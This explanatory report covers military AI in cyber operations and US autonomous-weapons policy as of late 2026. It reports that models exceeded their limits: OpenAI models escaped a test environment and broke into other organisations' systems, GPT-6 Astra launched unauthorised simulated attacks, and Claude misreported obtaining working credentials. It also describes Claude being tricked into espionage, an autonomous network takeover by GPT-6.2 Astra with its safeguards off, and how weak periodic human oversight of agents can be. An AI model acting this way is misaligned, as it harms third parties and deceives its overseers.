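Events in November 2026 suggest that hurried patching is dangerous. Outages hit Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) within days of each other. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the problems appeared to come from updates, patches and other malfunctions, and that the government saw no sign of an attack or of a link between the outages. According to *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages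 spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026), the Washington Sun cited three anonymous sources who said the NSA and bank executives had told members of Congress that attempts to fix flaws found by AI had caused the outages. If so, faster discovery had moved the bottleneck to testing and installing repairs.

Waiting has also become more dangerous. The journalist Nicole Perlroth, whom McAfee quotes, wrote that people and AI are finding flaws at three times last year's rate, and that attackers now exploit a flaw an average of seven days before a fix is available. Installing patches faster can't prevent those attacks, so defenders have to find the flaws first.

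### In service by late 2026

The US military has adopted automated searching for flaws much more readily than automated repair. By 2020 the Army, Navy and Air Force were using Mayhem, and the Pentagon had awarded its maker, ForAllSecure, a contract worth up to $45 million, according to SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon*. ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Moves To Production With The Department Of Defense* reports that military users wanted the company to concentrate on finding flaws. The company held back automatic patching because a customer who changes a supplier's software may break the licence or lose technical support.

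The 2025 systems are newer and harder to adopt. DARPA arranged for all seven to become open source and offered the teams another $1.4 million to integrate the systems into software that critical infrastructure uses. But the teams had built the systems to run on large groups of rented computers, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per project, while many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these maintainers need cheaper versions that run on one machine, and time to adapt their procedures.

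In October 2026 the US Army opened Project Gatekeeper, which automatically tests companies' code before the Army allows it onto its networks. It replaces a largely manual approval process that often took months. Mitchell (2026) reported in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that the Army will soon add leading AI models to help decide which flaws to fix first. Automation is much safer here than on a live network, because a false alarm delays a sale and the company can correct its code before any soldier depends on it.

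The Army's Project Griffin is also seeking AI agents that take defensive actions automatically on networks in use, according to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). An Army official warned that the agents could have vulnerabilities of their own, which would give attackers another way in.

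## AI agents in military cyber commands

By late 2026, AI agents were searching the US Army's network for intruders every day. The Army was also developing agents to stop intrusions automatically and others to attack foreign networks. Most public information comes from the United States and is about defence, because armed forces keep their attacks secret. The table sorts the American programmes by job.

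| Job | In use | Planned or requested | Secret or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching networks | Agents search the Army's network daily, and software flags threats for analysts | A complete protection team made up of agents | How many intruders the agents find or miss |
| Responding to intrusions | Automatic blocking of malware at the network's edge | Agents that act inside the Army's network | Which actions will need a person's approval |
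| Planning attacks | Pilot projects with AI | AI that helps develop targets and plan operations | Which operations have used it |
| Carrying out attacks | No confirmed case of an agent acting alone | ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army project for offensive agents | Reported use of an Anthropic model by the National Security Agency (NSA) |

### Watching the network

Army Cyber Command, the Army's part of US Cyber Command, set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build and train agents. The task force has about ten soldiers and civilians, and it gives each agent a job that people in the force also do, such as data engineer or network analyst. According to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*, a new agent works on a mission while a person watches, and the task force retrains it when it makes a mistake.

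By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" at work, as well as agents that played the attacker in tests, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. In October its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said the task force had mapped out an entire network protection team of agents. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reported that these agents practise in a closed test environment before people let them onto the Army's network. This came sooner than the Army expected. In July 2025, *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025) described a plan to reach "semi-autonomous digital agents by 2033".

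Ordinary analysts use simpler tools. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026), an Army article, describes NimbusAI, which searches the data that the Army collects from its networks. Soldiers used to search this data for threats themselves. Now the software identifies threats, and soldiers assess them and decide how to respond. An Army captain said this "empowers one analyst to act as many", so the tool addresses a shortage of people as much as the speed of attackers. However, analysts may never see an intrusion that the software misses.

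The Army has published one measure of such software's performance. Panoptic Junction, a prototype that directs monitoring tools towards a network's weakest points, detected 87% of malicious activity, according to Roman. The figure means little without a false alarm rate. Suppose, to use invented figures, that there are a million harmless events for each hostile one and the software wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000. The formula for the border detector in Korea gives 0.001 × 1,000,000 / 0.87, or about 1,150 false alarms for each real one. Few analysts could keep up with that, so the Army has good reason to let agents do the first sorting.

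### Who accepts the risk

According to DefenseScoop, Eubank told a conference in August that a person was still responsible for every risk, and that his command had not let any agents "assume risk on their own behalf". In military language, accepting risk means deciding that an action is worth the harm it might do and answering for the result. Under Eubank's rule, an agent could still act without asking, as long as a person had decided beforehand what it was allowed to do.

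Eubank's descriptions of human control varied. In August he said people were "in and on the loop". *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) quotes him as saying in October that all work was "human-in-the-loop", but it also reports that the teams of agents checked in with their human colleagues daily. An agent can take thousands of steps in a day, so daily check-ins give people much less control than approving each action would. Eubank has not specified which actions need approval.

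The rule is also temporary. Eubank prefaced it with "right now, today", and said in October that his command wanted to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". A board in the command decides which tasks an agent may carry out unsupervised.

He also said that none of the agents had yet strayed. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the agents had been working for only a few months, on narrow tasks, and outsiders can't check the claim. His evidence for their speed is also limited. He said an agent could do six months of an analytics support officer's work in two days, which would make it about 90 times faster, but he did not describe the work, its quality or how long people spent checking it.

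### Agents that respond

Machines already block malware at the edge of the Pentagon's network. Project Griffin would let AI agents act inside the Army's network too. Its published requirements, which DefenseScoop described in August, list seven kinds of action, from temporarily blocking some traffic to repairing a software flaw. Administrators would set the minimum confidence required for each level of action. They could also stop pending actions within seconds and reverse completed ones.

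Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future even autonomously", according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. He acknowledged that this raises legal and policy questions. By October the Army had narrowed more than 100 proposals to two companies, which it had not yet named.

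These safeguards have limits. If administrators require 95% confidence and the software's confidence estimates are accurate, up to one action in 20 could still be a mistake, or 50 a day if the software takes 1,000 actions. The undo function would reconnect a wrongly blocked user, but only after he had been cut off for some minutes. That delay could matter to a soldier in a firefight whose radio had gone dead, the case that worried Lt. Gen. Stanton.

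The project came out of an exercise in which the Army asked technology companies how it should respond to thousands of simultaneous AI-run attacks. DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes a scenario set in a future Indo-Pacific crisis, with attacks that adapted faster than human defenders could respond. Because the scenario assumed that people would be too slow, the exercise isn't evidence that they are. Eubank said afterwards that the Army would fall behind if AI only helped people do their existing jobs, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

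### Planning attacks

US Cyber Command requested $5 million for a programme called AI for Cyber Operations in the 2026 financial year and $138 million for 2027. According to the budget document quoted in Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026), part of the money would go to "AI enabled target development" and "automated planning", so that operators could prepare more attacks in less time. The rest would support intelligence, defence and shared needs such as training and access to language models for secret work.

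The increase is dramatic partly because the starting figure was low. According to Rudd, the command controls nearly $4 billion of the Pentagon's budget, so $138 million is about 3.5%. The command expects to spend less in later years: $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. It may plan to buy the tools once and then maintain them, or the later figures may be placeholders.

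Rudd told senators that many of the command's AI pilot projects were "having operational impacts today", but gave no examples. An unnamed official was less positive about how the command organises this work, saying that "everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing" (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*).

The national cyber strategy of March 2026 supports both the defensive and the offensive work. Besides agents, it promises AI tools that "detect, divert, and deceive" attackers. Analysts disagree about how new this is. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier policy. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes the sentence about agents as a major shift, because that sentence treats them as tools for attack as well as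 defence. Both can be right, since a strategy can follow earlier policy and still include a new kind of weapon. The strategy promises the agents but gives no evidence that they exist.

Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told Congress in April 2026 that AI would automate "lower risk areas" so that people could concentrate on work that needs rare skills.

### Carrying them out

The clearest evidence that the US military wants agents to carry out attacks comes from documents that Army Cyber Command sent to possible contractors. Biddle (2026) obtained them for The Intercept and reported on them in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*. The documents describe a project called ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would move through an enemy's computer systems by themselves and "neutralize" targets. That could mean disabling a target temporarily or permanently, or deleting something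 from it. The project is at an early stage, and no public evidence shows that the Army has used it.

The documents describe what the software should be able to do but don't settle whether a person would have to approve the target or the final step. The Army did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026).

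Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's chief AI officer until September 2026, said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool." But the command was testing several levels of oversight, and his promise would still allow an agent to attack while a supervisor watched. He also said that existing military rules protect hospitals and schools, and that the command checks whether a model follows them.

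The NSA, which shares a commander with Cyber Command, may already be further along. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* cites reports from June 2026 that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos, one of the company's most powerful models, in offensive operations. Those reports don't establish how much the model did by itself.

### China, Britain, Israel and NATO

Most evidence about China comes from its targets and from AI companies. In summer 2026 Taiwan announced a "first-of-a-kind" attack that used AI, and groups linked to China were suspected. According to Just Security, the Israeli company Dream concluded that agents took part from the first survey of government systems to the theft of data. China created a separate Cyberspace Force within its military in 2024, but it is unclear whether that force, an intelligence service or a contractor was responsible. It is also unknown what agents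 the Chinese military uses to defend its own networks.

Britain has published more about its use of AI in civilian cyber defence than in military operations. Its technology department and its National Cyber Security Centre reported in June 2026 that they were testing the use of leading AI models to defend government networks (DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab*). The National Cyber Force, which carries out Britain's offensive operations, has published principles that require its work to be accountable, precise and calibrated. It has given few details of its operations, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work AI does.

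In 2022 Israel announced a "Cyber Dome", a national system meant to use AI and large amounts of data to detect attacks and coordinate the response. A civilian agency runs it. The offensive work of Unit 8200, the military's electronic intelligence unit, is secret.

NATO agreed in 2024 to create an integrated centre for defending its networks. It relies on members to volunteer their own capabilities for cyberattacks, so any offensive AI agent in a NATO operation would probably belong to a member state and follow that state's rules.

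### The operation that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude for espionage. The group tricked the model into helping it target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

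The percentage is impressive but easy to misread. If it measured working time, and the AI's part took no time at all, the operation would be at most

1 / (share of work left to people) = 1 / 0.2 to 1 / 0.1 = 5 to 10

times faster. A share of the steps would be a different measure, because a few human decisions can take longer than thousands of automated steps. The estimate also comes from Anthropic alone, and some security researchers complained that the company released too little technical evidence for others to check.

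Claude also made mistakes, sometimes claiming to have obtained login details that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the attack still succeeded against several networks. But a spy can tolerate such errors better than an army can, because a spy who finds that an agent did not copy a file as it reported can try again. A commander may send aircraft into range of working missiles if an agent wrongly reports that it has shut down an air defence network.

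Today's models are considerably stronger, so the error rate of 2025 is a poor guide to what a state could do now.

### A test network with nobody guarding it

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published the results of its hardest test so far. The test network, Zero Energy, imitates a company's computer systems. Engineers had reviewed its design for security and had not planted a way in, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never took it over.

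GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs without human help. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute's blog post on the test puts the median cost at $168.

Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that restrict the model's public version. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. Nobody was defending the network, so activity that would have set off an alarm had no consequences. The result shows that the model can find its own route through a well-designed network, but not that it could do so against skilled defenders.

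Twelve successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%. The model's performance on other networks is even less certain, because all 12 runs took place on the same one. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

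The test shows little about the Army's own agents. Eubank said his command had avoided the leading commercial models, partly because of cost. Cyber Command, by contrast, wants to be able to use the strongest model available from any supplier or country.

### How much time defenders have

Security companies measure an intruder's speed by "breakout time", the time between entering one computer and moving to another on the same network. The American company CrowdStrike reported in its *2026 Global Threat Report* that the average for criminal groups fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds.

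If an alarm sounds five minutes after an intruder of average speed gets in, and an analyst needs 15 minutes to check it and act, the analyst finishes with nine minutes to spare. An analyst would be too slow to stop the fastest intruder, and only an automatic block could work.

In many cases, detecting an intruder takes longer than approving a response. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported in *M-Trends 2025* that intruders in the cases it investigated during 2024 had typically been inside the victim's network for 11 days before anyone noticed. A 15-minute wait for approval would add about a thousandth to that time. Faster detection would help these victims far more than automatic response, and it doesn't require people to hand over any decision to a machine.

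Both companies sell protection against intruders, and most of their customers are not armed forces. Militaries do not publish comparable figures for their own networks, so outsiders cannot check whether the Army's defenders are too slow.

The volume of attacks is a stronger reason to automate than the speed of a single intruder. As in a saturation attack on a ship, people might have time to deal with any one attacker but not with all of them. If 1,000 alarms arrived together and each needed a 15-minute check, the Army would need 625 analysts to finish the 250 hours of work in the 24 minutes left before an average breakout. AI also makes attacks on this scale affordable. At $168 a run, 1,000 attempts like those on Zero Energy would cost $168,000.

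### MonsterMind

In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who had leaked many of the agency's secrets the year before, described a programme called MonsterMind to the journalist James Bamford for a profile in *Wired*. He said the NSA was developing software that would watch internet traffic for signs of a foreign attack, block the attack automatically, and be able to strike back with no person involved.

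Snowden is the main public source for MonsterMind. The NSA declined to comment, and it is unclear whether the agency ever finished or used the software. The blocking he described is now ordinary, at least at the edge of the Pentagon's network, but MonsterMind would have done it nationwide. Snowden objected that this would require the NSA to examine nearly all private communications entering the country.

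His other objection was that attackers can disguise where they are. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, and the automatic reply might then hit a Russian hospital. Attackers commonly work through computers that belong to someone else, often in a third country. A defender who wants to strike back therefore has to answer several questions:

1. Which computer sent the hostile traffic?
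2. Who was controlling it?
3. Were they working for a government?
4. What else depends on that computer?

Software can often answer the first question in seconds, but the others may take weeks and require intelligence from outside the network. Even a correct answer to the first can lead to the wrong target, because the computer's owner may be another victim.

Automatic retaliation for a cyberattack could hit the wrong target. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into many American military computers. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had advised them. Automatic retaliation could have hit the Emirati provider. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla,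 a hacking group widely linked to Russian intelligence, had taken over the tools and computers of Iranian hackers and used them to spy on other countries. Automatic retaliation for that spying could have hit Iran.

If the third country also retaliates automatically, a single disguised attack could set off an exchange of attacks between the two states' automated systems. Both systems would be working properly, since each would correctly detect an attack from the other. People would have to discover the deception and stop the exchange, possibly after damage to both sides.

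Even a pause for human judgement may not prevent such mistakes if the rules favour action. In summer 2026 the White House ordered a programme that lets private companies attack foreign cybercriminals under government supervision. Just Security reports that officials are to assume a group is independent of any government unless intelligence clearly shows a connection. The order forbids operations likely to kill or seriously injure people but does not exclude AI agents.

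### Acting before a person has checked

The case for letting a machine act first is strongest on a defender's own network. An intruder who moves in 27 seconds leaves no time for approval, and a temporary block is easy to reverse. If the machine is wrong, it usually harms the organisation that chose to use it. The organisation can limit the harm by exempting essential connections, such as soldiers' radios, from automatic blocking. An enemy who learns what triggers a block might still try to make the system cut off legitimate users.

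The same reasoning only weakly supports automatic retaliation. Blocking the traffic stops that attack, so waiting to strike back usually does less harm than waiting to block. One exception is when an attacker floods a network with more traffic than it can filter. Even then, disabling one computer may achieve little if the attacker controls thousands.

Agents also pose a danger that MonsterMind did not, because they can choose targets nobody gave them. In summer 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into other organisations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, while trying to complete a narrow test. In September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Neither case required an enemy to deceive the model about where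 an attack came from. The researchers at Just Security think the worst outcome would be an operation that spreads, or appears to spread, into a nuclear-armed state's command systems and starts a crisis before anyone can explain. They think this is unlikely, but a supervisor who sees only a daily summary could not prevent it.

Instead of approving every action or none, commanders could authorise a short list of targets in advance, after people had examined who owns each computer and what depends on it, and let the machine act only against those. Aegis crews do something similar when they write doctrine statements before a battle. Such a list would answer Snowden's objection as long as it stayed accurate, but a computer's owner or purpose can change overnight. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require this approach, because it exempts cyber capabilities.

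## The US directive on autonomous weapons and what it exempts

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American rule on weapons that select their own targets. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for human judgment, and senior officials must approve some of them, but it bans no weapon. Guns and missiles that defend ships and bases are mostly exempt from senior approval, and the directive does not cover AI agents that attack or defend networks.

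The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The new version is longer, at 24 pages instead of 15, and adds a flowchart and a working group to help officials decide which weapons need approval, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. On 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive again by 3 September and then review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The law requires it to notify Congress's defence committees of any change within 30 days, but that notice need not be public.

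### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the United States called it "a flexible term" whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. People can exercise this judgment in advance, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. On this reading, an officer who switches Phalanx to automatic mode has exercised judgment, even though nobody approves each shot.

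The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop. That phrase never appears in it, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the 2012 version. Pentagon officials still describe the directive as requiring one. One said in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The text contradicts this. It defines autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator" and explains how to get one approved.

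The directive's glossary, which is more precise than its main rule, defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. By the same logic, a sentry gun set to fire on anyone who crosses a fence is autonomous, because its operator has described a class of people without selecting any of them.

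A semi-autonomous weapon may find targets, track them and present them to the operator, as long as the operator controls which ones are selected. That probably covers turrets like Bullfrog, which propose a target and wait for approval. But the directive's glossary doesn't specify how much time or information the operator needs, so a weapon whose operator approves every suggestion within a second would apparently still qualify.

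The directive does not set a maximum error rate. It requires realistic testing and weapons robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. A single figure would suit few weapons, since wrongly shooting down a drone is much less serious than wrongly shooting a person. But without a figure, the officials who approve a weapon also decide how many mistakes are acceptable.

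### The senior review

An autonomous weapon that doesn't qualify for an exemption needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before troops receive the weapon.

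In the first review, the officials check the design and the test plans. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for more input. Its method of choosing targets must account for the risk to people and things that are not targets. In the second review, the officials check whether tests and training have shown that people can use the weapon with the judgment the directive requires, and whether programmers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

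Four kinds of weapon skip this review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
2. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against "time-critical or saturation attacks".
3. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

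The second and third exemptions apply only to "materiel targets", meaning equipment. The 2012 version set the same limit by excluding humans as targets. The directive allows autonomous weapons that select people as targets, but they must go through the review. This applies even to weapons that fire tear gas or sponge-tipped bullets, because the fourth exemption also covers only equipment.

A fighter jet counts as materiel even with a pilot inside, however, so a gun that fires automatically at aircraft can qualify for the exemption. The rule therefore gives more protection to a person approaching a fence on foot than to the crew of a jet. The friendly jets that Patriot and Aegis crews mistook for missiles were all materiel in this sense.

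An exempt weapon still has to pass the normal tests, and its screens must clearly show what the machine will do and what the operator must do. The screen requirement is directly relevant to the 2003 accident in which a Patriot commander apparently did not realise that an order to prepare his launchers would fire a missile.

It is hard to tell how the review works in practice. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through it, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). A Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons in January 2023, and the department still gave no answer when DefenseScoop (2023) asked in October. The review may have discouraged proposals, the exemptions may have covered everything the services wanted, or the reviews may be secret.

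The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for an urgent military need. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to send Congress an unclassified notice of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason, the weapon and the expected duration (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). An earlier act requires annual reports to the defence committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Congress may therefore know much more about these weapons than the public does.

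### A ship's gun, a sentry gun and a cyber agent

The 2023 text treats the main kinds of automated weapon very differently.

| Weapon | Treatment | Reason in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires on missiles by itself under supervision | Exempt from senior review | Defends a crewed ship from a time-critical attack and targets equipment |
| Sentry gun that fires only on targets an operator has selected | Exempt from senior review | Semi-autonomous |
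| Sentry gun that can select and fire on people by itself | Senior review before development and before fielding, unless waived | No exemption allows people as targets |
| Agent that defends or attacks a computer network | Outside the directive | The directive excludes "cyberspace capabilities" |

The second row applies only if the gun has no automatic mode. A weapon like South Korea's Super aEgis II, which its owner can switch between manual and automatic fire, would need the review even if the owner promised never to use the automatic mode. The rule is sensible because such a promise is easy to break.

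The rule also covers later changes to a weapon. If the US military bought a gun that shot only at drones and then updated its software to select people, the new kind of target would require a review. Whether the review happened would depend on the service reporting the change, since the gun would look the same.

None of these distinctions matters for an agent on a network, because the directive does not cover such agents. It applies to "non-kinetic" force, so it covers an autonomous weapon that jams a radar, but not an agent that shuts down the same radar by breaking into its computer. It covers neither the agents that Task Force Lexington trains to defend the Army's network nor those the Army wants for attacks.

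### Reasons or custom

A rule based on the strength of the reasons would let a machine fire without approval when

attacks that succeed because approval comes too late × harm of each > wrong shots that approval would have prevented × harm of each

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten missiles attack a ship and a human must approve each shot at them. Approval comes too late for two missiles, which kill 20 sailors each. The same requirement prevents one mistaken shot at an aircraft with a crew of two, so it leads to 40 deaths and prevents two. On a quiet border with 100 false alarms for each intruder, there would be 1,000 false alarms for ten intruders. If the operator has several minutes to decide and correctly rejects 99% of the false alarms, waiting for approval lets no intruder through and prevents 990 mistaken shots, some of them at people.

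The directive's treatment of the two guns fits this comparison. It exempts defences against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and only when the target is equipment. The case for automatic fire is strongest under those conditions. A gun that selects people as targets gets more scrutiny, even though a mass attack on a border could make speed as important there as it is at sea.

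The supervision condition is weaker. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one an operator can stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Phalanx fires so fast that an alert supervisor could probably prevent a second mistake but not the first. Patriot's automatic mode also seems to qualify when it defends a base against missiles, although its record in 2003 is a good reason for senior officials to examine how crews will use it.

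Past practice also played a part, as the exempt weapons closely resemble those the military already had in 2012. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks, who signed the 2023 version, cited Aegis and Phalanx as proof that the department had used autonomy "for decades". Experience with a weapon is a good reason to trust it if someone has measured its errors, but long service alone doesn't show how often it would fire on a friendly aircraft.

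The third exemption is the hardest to justify by the need to react quickly or protect soldiers. A gun defending an uncrewed boat can be exempt from the review even though nobody is aboard, and the text doesn't require the attack to be time-critical or large. The exemption makes uncrewed vehicles easier to protect, and losing many of them could leave troops exposed, but that is a weaker reason than saving a crew from an imminent missile strike.

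Of the directive's exemptions, the one for cyber capabilities most clearly follows custom. According to DefenseScoop (2023), Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that the original directive had left cyber systems out, that other policies governed them, and that the department saw no need to add them "at this time". Much of the policy on offensive cyber operations is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it is as strict as the directive.

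The exclusion also covers a temporary block on the Army's own network and an automatic counterattack on a foreign computer, although the case for acting without approval is much weaker for the counterattack. A rule based on the strength of that case would treat the counterattack more like a sentry gun that fires on people.

The directive also excludes land mines, which fall under separate policies. A mine can kill a person without a human deciding to at that moment, and it has no sensor that can recognise a surrender, yet the directive places fewer requirements on it than on a sentry gun with cameras.

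In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande see another gap in the treatment of software that combines reports from many sensors and assigns targets to drones or missiles. They argue that people still read the directive as a rule about munitions, and that any software able to select and engage targets by itself should count as an autonomous weapon. Their definition follows the directive's own test, which depends on what the operator does. They also want the military to adopt such software faster, so they don't intend the wider definition to slow adoption.

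Widening the definition would still leave out programs that only recommend targets. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's model Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war with Iran in 2026. It also reported that the US mistakenly struck a girls' school that the military had labelled as a military site, reportedly because of outdated data. The strike led to scrutiny of how the military uses models like Claude and ChatGPT to help identify targets, although NOTUS did not report that a model selected the school. An officer who approves targets from a list depends on the labels much as a Patriot crew does, and the directive's senior review would not apply.

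### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies supplying AI models accept "any lawful use" of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts its military business.

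Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that the leading AI models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence and did not oppose them in principle.

The government replied that the military, not a supplier, decides how to use its tools within the law. Officials also said they did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but they refused to write that into the contract. The June memorandum made the government's position policy. It requires the Pentagon to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system that troops depend on. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads it as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit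 how the government uses their systems.

Anthropic worried that its model would choose the wrong target, while the government worried that a company might withdraw or alter a model during a war. Both worries can be justified. A good record for Phalanx would not resolve Anthropic's concern, because Phalanx checks radar tracks against a few fixed criteria and Claude is a language model. Tests of how often Claude picks the wrong target would help more than either side's public statements, though the results could change with each new model.

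The directive already required much of the testing needed to address Anthropic's concern. A new weapon that used Claude to attack people by itself would need the senior review. The deputy secretary could waive that review, and the Pentagon could rewrite the directive, but it could not change Anthropic's contract without the company's consent. Anthropic valued the contract as an independent check, and the government found it unacceptable for the same reason. The Pentagon has its own independent check, the operational testing office, but the Arms Control Association reported that the department's 2026 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

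On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That reasoning doesn't depend on whether Claude can select targets reliably. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported that the company asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In mid-November the appeals court's ruling still stood.

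### What the Senate would add

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would make the directive's review a legal requirement, so that the Pentagon could no longer abolish it alone. Covered weapons would have to let an operator supervise them and intervene, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Like the directive, it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying what levels are appropriate.

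Its most useful provision may be a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators of the Patriot accidents had only two disasters to work from. A record of near misses would help the military estimate how often a weapon nearly fires on the wrong target. Congress was still working on the annual defence act in early December.

### The talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026 on what a new agreement might contain. According to the Congressional Research Service, the group had considered both political declarations and binding rules by March. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a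 treaty there.

About 30 countries and 165 organisations have called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The United States does not support one, and in 2023 it issued a non-binding declaration on military AI that 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. That same year, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic listed the United States among ten countries that had consistently resisted negotiating a binding treaty, along with Russia, China, India, Israel, South Korea and Britain. Russia argues that existing law is enough. China has supported a ban in principle since 2018, but only on a narrow class of weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started, so the ban would not cover any supervised gun, even one that fires on people.

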